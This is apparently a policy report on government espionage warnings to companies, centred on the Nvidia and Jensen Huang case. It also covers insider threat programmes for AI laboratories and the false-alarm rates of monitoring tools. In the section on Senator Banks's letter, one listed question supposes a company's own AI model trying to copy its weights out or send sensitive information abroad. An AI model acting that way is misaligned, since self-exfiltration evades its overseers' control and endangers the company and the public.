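The board's words suggest that it learned of the spying allegation from the press. On 8 November it announced an independent investigation "in light of recent reporting" that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, according to Bot Mutiny's *Jensen Huang Resigns From Nvidia; 8-K Gives No Reason* (2026). As of early December, nobody had publicly produced evidence of a defensive briefing to Huang or the board. That doesn't quite prove there was none, since a government agent could have spoken privately to someone in Nvidia's security department. Huang's word may not settle the question either, because AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026) mentions contradictory testimony from the company's top lawyer.

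Jan Goldman, the former intelligence official who wrote the article in The Conversation, infers instead that no agency had warned of a threat, because Trump wrote after the reinstatement that the government had no reason to think Huang's return endangered national security. But Trump may only have disagreed with the agencies, and Rubio's memo was itself a warning, though it seems never to have left the government.

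The administration was quicker to speak to Nvidia when the news was good. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to assure the board about Huang's return. So officials had no practical difficulty reaching the directors.

Congress has mostly asked what Nvidia knew. Constantin's *House chairs ask Jensen Huang to explain reported spy link* (2026) reports that three House committee chairs invited Huang to a closed briefing in early November. Lawmakers questioned him for more than 11 hours on 1 December. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee then accused him of "willful blindness". If the FBI had briefed Huang and kept a record, lawmakers would now know whether he ignored a warning or never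 got one.

### The warnings to Feinstein and Swalwell

No U.S. statute entitles a company to a defensive briefing. The FBI decides whether to give one, whom to tell and how much to say. The best-known defensive briefings it has given were to politicians.

In about 2013 the FBI told Senator Dianne Feinstein it was concerned about a member of her California staff. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2018 that he was her driver, and that someone he had befriended in Asia turned out to have links to Chinese intelligence. Feinstein said the FBI believed China might be seeking him out for information. She said he had no access to sensitive material and that she made sure he left her office immediately. Prosecutors never charged him.

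In a briefing in about 2015, the FBI warned Eric Swalwell, then a California congressman, about Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. He cut off contact with her. Fang left the country that year, and prosecutors have not charged her. Axios reported in 2020 that she had raised money for Swalwell's campaign and helped place an intern in his office. Officials did not accuse Swalwell of wrongdoing, and the House Ethics Committee closed its inquiry in 2023 without taking action.

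Alice Huang's case is closer to Fang's, since both concern an outsider who got to know a powerful person. In such cases, the FBI needs the target to believe the warning and keep their distance, but nobody has to lose a job. Feinstein's case was harder on the person under suspicion, an employee who lost his job at least partly because of intelligence he probably never had a chance to challenge.

Members of Congress are also easier to brief than executives because their office gives them access to classified information, whereas a chief executive normally needs a clearance. In August 2020 Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI director to consider a defensive briefing before seeking secret surveillance of a federal candidate or elected official, and to record the reasons if he decided against giving the briefing instead. The order did not cover chief executives.

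### Who may hear classified information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the main rules on access to classified information. Under section 4.1, a person needs an agency's decision that they are eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know". Jensen Huang had a need to know about a spy in his circle, but that met only one of the three conditions.

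In an emergency, Section 4.2 lets an agency head authorise disclosure to someone who is not otherwise eligible when this is necessary "to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland". The agency must keep the disclosure to a minimum, and the information stays classified. A friendship that has lasted a year or more is hard to present as an emergency, although an official could argue that advanced chips are vital to defending the homeland.

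Agencies have more ordinary ways round the problem. They can grant a clearance for a single occasion. Reuters reported that in 2013 the FBI gave bank executives one-day clearances so that they could hear who was attacking their websites. Agencies can also declassify a fact, or write a "tearline", a version of a secret report that gives the substance without revealing the source or the method. The name comes from printing the releasable part below a line, where the reader could tear it off. A report of an intercepted call might become "a foreign service is interested in your chief executive through a business contact in Southeast Asia".

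Removing a source's name from a tearline won't hide them if only one person could have known the fact, and removing enough detail to hide them may leave the company unable to recognise its own situation. The FBI may also need permission to share the intelligence, because an agency or foreign government that supplies it can insist on approving any further disclosure.

These limits do not fully explain why the government did not warn Nvidia. The president has authority over classified information and, according to published accounts, knew of the suspicion in 2025, so he could have approved a short warning.

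### Surveillance, grand juries and personal files

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs much of the US government's secret monitoring in spy cases. Officials may disclose what they collect under it only for lawful purposes, which include warning a likely victim, and they must follow procedures that limit what they share about Americans. The FBI's procedures for one large programme, which targets foreigners abroad, allow it to give information to a private company that can help prevent serious economic harm.

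The limits matter more when an intercepted conversation includes an American. Alice Huang is a Chinese citizen, but Jensen Huang is American, and any intercepted conversation between them would have included his communications as well as hers. If agents had described such a conversation to Nvidia's board, they would have disclosed details of his private life to his colleagues. They could have avoided most of that disclosure by speaking to him alone.

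The Act also restricts the use of surveillance as evidence. Using the material in a criminal case requires the attorney general's advance approval, and prosecutors who use it against a defendant must tell the defendant about the surveillance. The FBI may therefore share a fact with a company on condition that the company does nothing with it that might end up in court, which rules out many of the steps a company would want to take.

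Grand jury secrecy is stricter but narrower. A grand jury is the panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in private and decides whether to indict. Rule 6(e) of the federal criminal rules forbids jurors, prosecutors and the agents who assist them to reveal what happens before the grand jury. Congress has added exceptions that let them tell other officials about foreign spying, but none covers a warning to a private employer. The rule does not bind witnesses, so a company that receives a subpoena can usually discuss it. It also does not cover what agents learned in some other way, such as from an informant.

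The Privacy Act of 1974 is the weakest of these barriers. It forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's records without written consent, unless an exception applies. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not have protected Alice Huang unless she held a green card. One exception lets agencies disclose records for "routine uses" they have published. The FBI's have long included disclosure to someone who may be the target of a crime, as far as this helps protect life or property. An FBI agent can therefore probably warn a company about a suspected thief. The agent still has to justify each detail, which is a good reason to leave out an employee's debts or marriage.

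### Why the duty to warn stops at physical harm

American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn, but it would not have applied to Nvidia. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, an agency must warn the intended victim, or whoever is responsible for protecting that person, when it has credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. It does not cover theft, blackmail over an affair or an attempt to recruit an engineer.

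This is probably because a death can't be reversed and specific threats to kill are fairly rare. Attempts to collect commercial information are routine. Cleared firms report about 30,000 suspicious contacts every year, and a duty to investigate each one and warn the company concerned would take up much of the agencies' time.

Officials can waive the duty to warn, even about threats to life, if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations. A duty to warn about theft would surely have the same exception, and officials would use it more freely when only money was at risk.

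The directive could apply if a foreign service threatened to kidnap an AI engineer's brother. But the agency would only have to warn the brother or his protectors, not the engineer's employer.

### Sources, suspects and the case for waiting

Agencies also keep quiet because a warning can expose their source. In the James Harper missile case, the source was a Polish intelligence officer. If agents had told Harper's wife's employer what was missing, the employer would have changed its locks and questioned its staff. Polish authorities might then have checked which of their officers had known about Harper, and they could have identified the source and killed him.

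To warn an organisation, agents also have to choose someone in it to trust, and they may choose the wrong person. In 2016 the FBI considered giving Donald Trump's campaign a defensive briefing about Russia but decided against it. Bill Priestap, the official in charge, told the Justice Department's inspector general that if the campaign were briefed, anyone in it who was working with the Russians would probably change tactics or cover up what they had done. The decision remains controversial.

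Nvidia may have presented a similar problem. NBC News reported that Megaspeed and related firms were under criminal investigation over alleged chip smuggling. Nvidia had sold Megaspeed the chips. Investigators might have wanted to know what Nvidia's staff had noticed before telling the staff anything. According to the Bloomberg report that Yildirim summarises, the Justice Department at some point asked the Commerce Department to pause its own Megaspeed case. Prosecutors often ask for such a pause to protect a criminal inquiry.

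Still, this argument had weakened by the autumn of 2025. Alice Huang already knew that Singapore's authorities were interested in her, so a discreet warning to Jensen Huang was less likely to tip her off. After newspapers printed her name, there was very little left to hide. Tom's Hardware's *President Trump says the FBI is investigating Jensen Huang’s affair* reports that Trump said in early November that the FBI was investigating the relationship. The commentator Julia Curlee (2026) notes that Jensen Huang has said the FBI never questioned him, and concludes that somebody ordered agents not to look. That is possible, but agents sometimes leave the main witness until last, and there is no public evidence of such an order.

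Waiting does delay protective measures. At the Senate hearing, Lisa Blunt Rochester asked whether Huang still used the phone and laptop that Alice Huang had been able to access. He said he had new ones and had returned the old ones to Nvidia. With an early warning, Nvidia's security staff could have examined the devices while he was still using them and made sure a colleague was present whenever he met Megaspeed's executives.

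### What an employer can do with a vague warning

Suppose the FBI does warn a company, but says only that a foreign service may have recruited someone on a certain team. In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, but it can't dismiss them for an illegal reason. If a company hears that Iran is recruiting and dismisses its only Iranian engineer, a jury may well see that as discrimination by national origin.

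Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, has a national security exception for jobs that are subject to a security requirement under a government programme, when the employee has not met the requirement. A cleared firm can rely on this exception if an engineer loses a clearance that the job needs. The exception doesn't protect an uncleared startup that acts on a phone call from an FBI agent, because the call is not a security requirement under a government programme.

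The company also has to be careful about what it tells people, because calling someone a spy accuses them of a crime, and they can sue for defamation if the accusation is false. California law protects statements made without malice between people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, so a founder can generally discuss the suspicion with the head of security and a lawyer. The founder would have much weaker protection for telling the whole office or calling the next company the engineer applies to. A report to the FBI is protected unless the person making it knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true.

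Federal law bars private employers from using lie detectors on staff except in narrow cases. One exception allows a test during an investigation into a specific loss, but the employer must reasonably suspect a particular employee and give the grounds in writing, and a vague warning doesn't supply those grounds.

If the engineer sues, the company will probably have to defend itself without the FBI's help. The Justice Department's rules bar agents from testifying or handing over files without its permission, which it is unlikely to give where the source is secret. The company would therefore have to tell the court that it acted on information it can't produce.

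The warning may also be wrong. An FBI agent told officials at the University of Tennessee that Anming Hu, an engineering professor, had links to China's military. The university suspended Hu after his arrest in 2020 and later dismissed him. At Hu's trial, the agent admitted that the claim was incorrect, the Knoxville News Sentinel reported. A judge acquitted Hu in 2021, and the university gave him his job back, but he had lost well over a year of his career.

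British employers need a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss staff who have served long enough to be protected. In *Leach v Office of Communications* (2012), the Court of Appeal considered a regulator that had dismissed an economist after police told it he might be a danger to children. The regulator won, but the judges held that an employer must test what the authorities tell it as far as it can, rather than simply believe it. A company that dismisses a suspected foreign agent after a warning from MI5 should expect a tribunal to ask what it did to check the information.

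The safest response to a warning with very little detail is to review the access logs of everyone on the team, which accuses nobody. If the logs then show that one engineer copied 400 files to a private account, the company has its own evidence that doesn't depend on where the engineer was born.

### The startup at three levels of disclosure

In a variation on the earlier example, an engineer at the 40-person startup kept talking to the consultant in Singapore. An FBI source inside the foreign intelligence service reports that someone on the startup's six-person data team has sold two documents and agreed to copy the model weights next month. The engineer's name appears in intercepted messages. Nobody at the startup has a security clearance.

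At the lowest level, the FBI tells the founder that foreign services are using consultancies in Singapore to reach people who work on medical AI. It could say the same to a hundred other companies, so the warning doesn't endanger the source. The founder can then give a talk and ask staff to report paid consulting calls. An engineer who has just been approached for the first time may well come forward, but the engineer who has already sold two documents may stop or may just become more careful.

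At the next level, the founder gets a tearline: a consultancy under foreign control has paid someone on the data team. That narrows the search to six people, but a founder who dismissed one of them on this basis alone would pick the wrong person five times out of six. In practice the odds would probably be worse, because if two of the six were born in the country concerned, suspicion would fall on them, even though the recruit could just as well be an American-born colleague with gambling debts. But the founder knows enough to check all six people's logs and to require a second approval for access to the weights before next month. This could prevent the theft even if the founder never learned who had planned it.

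At the highest level, the FBI gives the founder a clearance for a day and reveals the engineer's name, the payments and the plan. The founder can now search that engineer's logs, find the two documents and act on them much as Google did with Linwei Ding. But the founder can't tell a co-founder or the company's lawyer how the search began unless they are cleared too. The FBI may also ask the founder to wait three weeks while it finds out who runs the consultancy, which is a lot to ask of a company whose entire value could be stolen in an afternoon. A reasonable compromise would be to move the weights to a new system, describe the move as maintenance and leave the engineer's other access alone.

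The second level looks best for most startups, especially if the FBI can add a date. Telling the founder to look at the transfers from the second week of May would help more than giving a name, because it would lead to evidence that the company owns and can use in court. But a date could endanger the source if only a few people in the foreign intelligence service knew when the documents arrived. The founder would have to trust the FBI to judge that risk.

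### A clearer duty to warn

The simplest reform would be to extend Directive 191 to the theft of strategically important technology, so that agencies would have to warn a company whenever they had credible and specific information about such a theft. Companies would welcome this at first. But officials would have to decide which technology counts, which is also a problem for David Feith's threshold, and they would be under pressure to warn early to avoid being blamed later for keeping quiet. Employers handle warnings worst when the evidence is thin. More people in Anming Hu's position would lose their jobs, and executives would soon learn to ignore other warnings.

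Government warnings about hacking offer another model. In 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to produce unclassified reports of cyber threats that name the company being targeted, and to get them to that company quickly. This approach suits cyber threats because a company can block a malicious address without harming anyone. A report about a recruitment attempt could be similarly harmless if it named only the target.

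Barr's rule for politicians could also be adapted. When an agency came to believe that a foreign service was cultivating a senior person at an important AI company, a named official would have to decide within, say, 60 days whether to give a warning. An official who decided against it would record the reasons and review the decision every few months. This would not endanger a source, and it would take little work because it would cover perhaps a few dozen people. Letting the congressional intelligence committees read the reasons would make it harder for officials to write "ongoing investigation" every time. The committees already oversee far more sensitive operations, though some agencies would still object that committees leak.

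Such a rule would not have guaranteed Jensen Huang a warning, because a president who had heard the evidence could still have chosen to do nothing. But it would have produced a document showing who made the decision and why, and Congress would not have had to spend 11 hours trying to learn this from Huang, who says he wasn't told.

The case for a duty to warn is strongest when the person warned is the target and is not under suspicion, as in Swalwell's case. That person can act on the warning without further evidence, and loses an acquaintance if it is wrong. When the warning is about an employee, as in Feinstein's case, a mistake can end someone's career, so the FBI should have to show stronger evidence before it warns the employer, and should help the employer find evidence of its own. Slow warnings about talent programmes also did harm, but they were general and named nobody.

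Any of these rules would also need someone at the company to receive the message. The FBI can call the chief executive when the target is an engineer, but if the target is the chief executive, the FBI may need to tell the board as well, in case the executive doesn't listen. Nvidia had no board chair until November 2026, when it appointed its first on the day it announced Huang's resignation. A company can prepare at no cost by choosing one director to take calls about the chief executive and giving that director's number to the local FBI office.

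## Government insider threat frameworks applied to an AI company

A company that gets a vague warning, or none, has to find a foreign agent through its own insider threat programme. American and British agencies have published several models for such programmes. The American models began as a response to a leak of government secrets, and their compulsory parts still mainly protect classified information.

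### From WikiLeaks to private companies

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. The order's text does not mention the leak, but Route Fifty reported it under the headline *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets* (2011).

President Obama's *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) required every agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official and set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which the attorney general and the director of national intelligence lead together. The task force had a year to write standards that would bind the whole executive branch.

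The standards came out slightly late, in November 2012. ODNI's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces them. Their main idea is that one team should see what separate offices know. An unreported foreign trip, a new debt and a burst of downloads may each look unremarkable to the office that learns of it. Agencies must also monitor classified networks and train their staff. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021), a one-page chart, a new programme can start with one classified network and cover the rest later.

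The 2012 standards still apply. In November 2018 the National Insider Threat Task Force added a "maturity framework" for agencies that want to go beyond them. Three other models are open to private companies:

- The National Counterintelligence and Security Center published a guide for critical infrastructure in March 2021. The current file, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024), dates from September 2024. AI is not one of the 16 infrastructure sectors, although information technology is, and any company can use the advice.
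- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued its guide in 2020 and revised it on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.
- Britain's NPSA last updated its *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* (2023) in July 2023. It has since added a short statement of five principles, which WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026) noted in March 2026.

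### What each framework asks for

The table leaves out CISA's guide, which covers workplace violence as well as theft. In the 2026 revision, CISA added advice on remote work, access control, visitor screening and hostile departures. It also added material on attackers who use AI to deceive employees. The new material does not cover AI systems with their own access, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out, and an AI company has many of these systems.

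| | Federal agencies must | Counterintelligence Center advises | NPSA advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Appoint a senior official, write a policy and report yearly to the agency head | Put one senior executive in charge, with access to the head of the organisation | Get visible support from the board |
| Vetting | Keep evaluating security files, including foreign travel, contacts and finances | Not one of its nine elements | Screen people according to the job |
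| Access control | Limit classified material to cleared people who need it | Identify the "crown jewels" and everyone who can reach them | Combine physical and technical barriers with personnel security |
| Monitoring | Record user activity on classified networks and tell users so | Use monitoring software, including on ordinary networks | Review staff for possible security problems |
| Reporting | Train cleared staff and give them a secure way to report | Settle in advance who receives a report and how far it goes | Make sure staff know the rules |
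| Response | Manage inquiries centrally and document each one | Involve personnel, legal, privacy and security staff | Investigate and discipline proportionately |
| Employee support | Not in the minimum standards | Offer crisis help, financial counselling and peer support | Recognise personal problems that affect work and deal with them |

Cleared firms also have binding duties under a federal regulation, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) summarised in its May 2026 *Industrial Security Letter*. The letter itself has no legal force. A cleared firm must write an insider threat plan and appoint a senior official, who has to be a US citizen with a clearance as high as the firm's. It must train cleared employees before they see classified material and every year afterwards, report information that casts doubt on anyone's fitness for a clearance, and inspect its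 own programme annually. DCSA checks that firms comply.

Like the other clearance rules, these duties need not cover a company's own model weights. For an AI company without a clearance, everything in the table is advice. Such a company still has to obey employment and privacy law, and NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* recommends that employers take legal advice before they change how they monitor staff.

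Congress has begun to add insider threat requirements through defence contracts. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework of AI security standards that covers insider threats (Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA*, 2025). Senator Jim Banks has promoted a provision that would make AI companies with government contracts report potential insider threats (Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*). The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that had only been introduced in June 2026, would apply to companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. The incidents it covers include foreign attempts to access AI secrets through "compromised personnel" or "covert affiliations". None of these measures would cover a company without government contracts.

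### Critical roles at a laboratory of 4,000

Suppose an American AI laboratory with 4,000 employees decides to follow the Counterintelligence Center's guide. It first identifies its crown jewels, which the Center defines as anything whose theft or destruction would damage or destroy the enterprise. These are its model weights, training code, unreleased research results and perhaps a chip design.

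The laboratory then lists the people who can reach them. Job titles are a poor guide, since a junior engineer on call may have wider access than a vice-president. The list might come to 300 people:

- engineers who run the clusters where the weights are stored;
- researchers who can load the full weights or who know why a training run worked;
- administrators who can grant access or delete logs;
- executives, and the assistants who handle their papers and book their rooms;
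- the insider threat team itself, which can see what everyone else does.

The laboratory's own insider threat analysts are easy to overlook as recruitment targets. A foreign service that recruited one would learn which employees had debts and which were already under suspicion. Federal agencies must restrict insider threat records to the staff who need them, and the laboratory should have someone outside the team review the analysts' searches.

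### Conduct that triggers a review

The Center tells organisations to look for "anomalous" behaviour and put it in context, but leaves them to decide what counts as anomalous. The security company Trellix gives one answer in its *Insider Risk Policy* (2026), whose headings include performance at work, technical activity, finances, alcohol, and personal and criminal conduct. A laboratory that opened a review whenever something came up under any of these headings would spend much of its time reviewing people with ordinary personal problems, such as a divorce.

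An AI company would do better to separate what employees do with their access from what is happening in their lives. Copying weights to an unapproved location should trigger a review on its own, as should switching off a log, hiding an outside job or repeatedly asking for data unrelated to one's project. A debt or a bereavement alone should lead only to an offer of help. If the same employee has a debt and keeps asking for unrelated data, the team should consider both together, which is the reason for pooling the information.

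Nationality, relatives abroad and complaints about safety should not be triggers. Obama's order barred agencies from using these programmes to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing. That rule does not bind a private laboratory, but the laboratory could write it into its own policy, so that an analyst who comes across an employee's messages to a regulator knows to stop reading.

### Who decides, and what help comes first

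The Center says an insider threat programme is usually "the facilitator" and not the responder. CISA also recommends a team drawn from several disciplines in its January 2026 guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*.

At the laboratory, an analyst could check an alert without seeing the employee's name. To learn the name and open the full logs, the analyst would need the agreement of a panel of three, one each from security, personnel and legal. The panel could ask the employee's manager whether the work explains the activity, but the manager would not have a vote, because he or she might protect a favourite or punish a critic. Only the senior official could suspend someone or call the FBI, but an analyst who saw model weights leaving the laboratory could cut off access at once and explain afterwards.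 Such a panel at Google might have asked for the logs that the company did not search when it first questioned Linwei Ding.

An engineer on the list of 300 might start working at odd hours and ask twice for access to another team's data. If the panel finds no copying, and the manager learns that the engineer has been paying for a parent's medical care and wanted to move to the other team, which pays more, the laboratory can offer financial counselling, a loan or the transfer. If the engineer says that a stranger has offered to pay the bills in return for "market research", the laboratory can offer the same legal advice and temporary move it would offer any employee under foreign pressure. NZSIS's *Secure your team* similarly advises employers to notice the signs early and de-escalate.

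Discipline would follow only if the engineer had knowingly broken a rule. This order makes sense because the Center found that, in the vast majority of documented cases, the person had not started out as a threat. An NPSA study of insider acts, cited in its *Understanding insider threats*, also describes employees who joined without malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later. But documented cases include only insiders who were discovered, and a trained foreign agent who applied for the job on a spy service's orders may be less likely to be discovered.

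### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that four of the laboratory's 4,000 employees are foreign agents, and that its monitoring software flags 90 percent of foreign agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These rates are generous, because the software has to distinguish spies from engineers who open the same files. Mika Aalto, who runs a security training company, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles".

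The software would flag 90 percent of the four agents, or 3.6 on average. It would also flag 1 percent of the other 3,996 employees, or about 40. Of roughly 44 people flagged, fewer than four are agents:

3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 39.96) = 0.083, or about 8 percent.

The software usually classifies both agents and innocent employees correctly, but about 11 of every 12 people it flags are innocent because innocent employees far outnumber agents. A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that an employee is an agent from one in 1,000 to about one in 12. That is enough to justify a discreet look at the logs, but not nearly enough to justify a dismissal.

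The laboratory does not know how many real agents it has, and the fewer there are, the smaller the share of flags that are correct. With one agent, about 2 percent of flags are correct. With none, all 40 flags are false alarms, and the laboratory may wrongly conclude that it has agents who are very well hidden.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the software checks everyone monthly and its mistakes fall at random, it will flag about 450 innocent employees, or more than one in ten, at least once in a year. In practice the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as engineers whose job is to move large files, and those people would have good reason to resent it.

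### What a second check changes

The laboratory can run a second check on everyone the first check flags. The table shows the average result for each of three versions of the second check, after the first has flagged 3.6 agents and 40 others.

| Second check | Agents still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |
| As accurate as the first, and independent | 3.2 | 0.4 | 89% |
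| Independent but weaker: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 2.9 | 4 | 42% |
| Catches 90%, but repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 3.2 | 20 | 14% |

An independent check makes mistakes for different reasons from the first check. Suppose the first check flagged an engineer for downloading 300 files. A second program that also measures download volume will flag the same engineer and add almost no information. It would be better to check whether the engineer's project needed those files, or whether door records match the download times.

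Each extra check also lets some agents through. The laboratory misses 10 percent of them with one check and 19 percent after adding a second, equally accurate one. It should therefore use the second check to decide whom to investigate by name, and keep the logs on people who pass in case new evidence arrives.

Monitoring fewer people would also help. If all four agents were among the 300 people with critical access, and equally accurate software monitored only that group, 55 percent of the people it flagged would be agents. If only two of the agents were in the group, the figure would fall to 38 percent and the software would miss the other two. Some protections work without flagging anyone. For example, requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights hinders all four agents.

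The laboratory would also have to test whether its software catches 90 percent. The Center recommends exercises in which a team poses as the adversary. If trusted employees staged 20 thefts and the software caught 18, the measured rate would be 90 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. A real spy may also be more patient than the employees in the exercise, and so harder to catch.

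### Senator Banks's letter to nine companies

On 29 April 2026 Senator Banks and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) gives the full text. The senators asked each company:

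1. how it vets staff, detects insider threats and monitors people with privileged access;
2. which insider weaknesses the leading AI companies share, and which remedies matter most;
3. whether it can robustly protect its weights from Chinese actors, and what it would need if not;
4. how many people have privileged access to weights or closely related assets, and how that number has changed;
5. how many Chinese nationals it employs, and how many of them have such access;
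6. which roles, if any, it closes to Chinese nationals, and how it screens and monitors people in the most sensitive ones;
7. whether it has a policy of telling the government when a foreign-linked actor may have taken weights or other sensitive information;
8. whether it has such a policy for cases where one of its own models tries to copy weights out or send sensitive information to China;
9. what help from Congress or the government would be useful.

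The senators' published text sets a deadline of 26 May, while Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gives 20 May. The senators asked for written answers and did not ask the companies to publish them. Full public answers to several of the questions would help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets.

The fourth question is probably the most useful. A company that can't say how many people can reach its weights hasn't taken the first step in the Center's guide. If the number is growing quickly, the company can do something about it. The answer to the seventh would show whether a company has decided in advance to call the government, as federal agencies and cleared firms must.

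The questions about Chinese nationals are harder to defend as a way of finding spies. Suppose 400 of the laboratory's 4,000 employees are Chinese nationals, and three of its four foreign agents are among them. If the laboratory treated all 400 as suspects, fewer than 1 percent of its suspicions would be correct, a far worse rate than the imperfect software's, and it would miss the fourth agent. The senators cited a report that China's government puts pressure on Chinese citizens working abroad on advanced AI. That is a good reason to offer those employees more help, but closing jobs to them gives them less reason to ask for it. Export rules can require a licence before some foreign nationals see certain technology, so a company may sometimes have to ask about citizenship, but that doesn't make citizenship a sign of disloyalty.

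### Whether the programmes work

There is little evidence that insider threat programmes deter or detect spies. The Center calls the task force's model a widely recognised best practice, but its guide gives no figures for spies caught or thefts prevented. The task force shares its paper on trends in agencies' annual reports from 2018 to 2020 only with government partners. Deterrence is especially hard to measure, because an employee who considers selling a file and decides against it rarely tells anyone.

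Commercial surveys don't settle whether insider threat programmes work. In one survey cited by SecureWorld, 77 percent of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months. That figure includes files emailed to the wrong address, and the survey didn't compare organisations that have a programme with similar ones that don't.

Failures in government are more informative. Edward Snowden left the United States with National Security Agency files in May 2013, around the deadline for agencies to set up their insider threat programmes, so his case is weak evidence of how a finished programme performs. The case of Jack Teixeira is stronger evidence against the programmes. He was an Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, about ten years after the standards came out. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had noticed him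 looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some deliberately withheld part of what they knew because they feared security officials would overreact.

In the two best-documented AI cases, a tip exposed Ding at Google, and a physical search of a room found the recorder at OpenAI. These cases support the Center's view that the most effective "sensors" are other employees and managers, provided they are willing to speak, but two cases are too few to prove that monitoring software is useless.

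The main objection to these programmes is that employees who feel watched may stop reporting, which would leave the company without its best source of information and reliant on software that is usually wrong. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that personnel security can seem "intrusive and untrusting". Aalto, who sells an alternative, says that "fear-based monitoring" has failed to change behaviour.

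RUSI proposes making trust the purpose of personnel security, and adds that high-trust organisations are on average more innovative and waste less money on bureaucracy. Success may also partly explain the trust, since it is easier to trust colleagues at a company that is doing well. More practically, the Center advises leaders to decide what employees should report and to whom, who else will see the report, and whether the company will protect the reputation of the person named in it. An engineer who knows that a report leads first to a quiet check and an offer of help has less reason to fear that it will ruin a friend.

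Some of the Center's other advice could undermine this. It suggests that open networks may reveal more about a person's behaviour than the most sensitive ones. For a company, that could mean monitoring ordinary browsing and chat, which at an AI laboratory would produce many more false alarms and expose a great deal of private life. The Center also notes that a company need not call the programme an "insider threat" programme. A gentler name may encourage people to come forward, but if employees discovered that a team with such a name had been reading their messages, they would probably trust it less than an honestly named security office.

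Federal agencies display notices that they monitor their networks, and employees with security clearances sign agreements acknowledging the monitoring. A laboratory could go further and tell its staff each year how many reviews it opened, how many people it cleared and how many it disciplined. With software like that in the example, it would have to report that nearly everyone flagged had done nothing wrong. That would be awkward for the security team, but it would also give managers a reason not to treat a colleague under review as guilty.

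## The June 2026 order to help AI companies and the resources behind it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told four senior officials to help AI companies protect their technology, and suggested they could help vet the companies' staff. The instruction is a single paragraph, section 4(c), in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals mostly with how the armed forces and spy agencies should buy and use AI. The officials' 120-day deadline passed on 3 October. By early December no agency had publicly named a company that had joined or explained what the vetting help would be.

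### What section 4(c) requires

The four officials are the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). They must form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", in consultation with the president's science adviser. Trump suggested six kinds of help:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks AI systems to find weaknesses;
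- assistance with personnel vetting;
- security research that companies could not undertake alone;
- better physical and computer security for data centres;
- technical support like the support that defence contractors get.

The officials must form partnerships, but they don't have to offer any particular item on this list. The only threat Trump singled out in the paragraph was distillation, the copying of a model through its public interface. Officials could reasonably say they had done what he asked if they helped two laboratories block distillation but never screened any job applicants.

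They also don't have to report on their progress with the partnerships. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies, and he does require agency heads to report any exception in writing within 30 days. He attached no new money to the partnerships, and a company can't sue if the help never arrives.

FBI Director Kash Patel is one of the memorandum's 15 addressees but not one of the four officials. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) named the FBI among the agencies that should build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. That phrase comes from a passage about getting the newest models to government staff quickly, not about protecting the companies. The FBI keeps its existing powers, and the Director of National Intelligence could bring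 it into the partnerships. But the FBI has no deadline under section 4(c), even though it is the agency most companies would call about a suspected foreign agent and it could arrest one. The Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls on AI chips, is not an addressee.

The other four are sensible choices. The defence secretary controls the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations and supervises firms cleared for classified work. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has its own counterintelligence staff. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which combines intelligence from across the government to spot campaigns such as Chinese efforts to recruit scientists (Government Executive, 2025).

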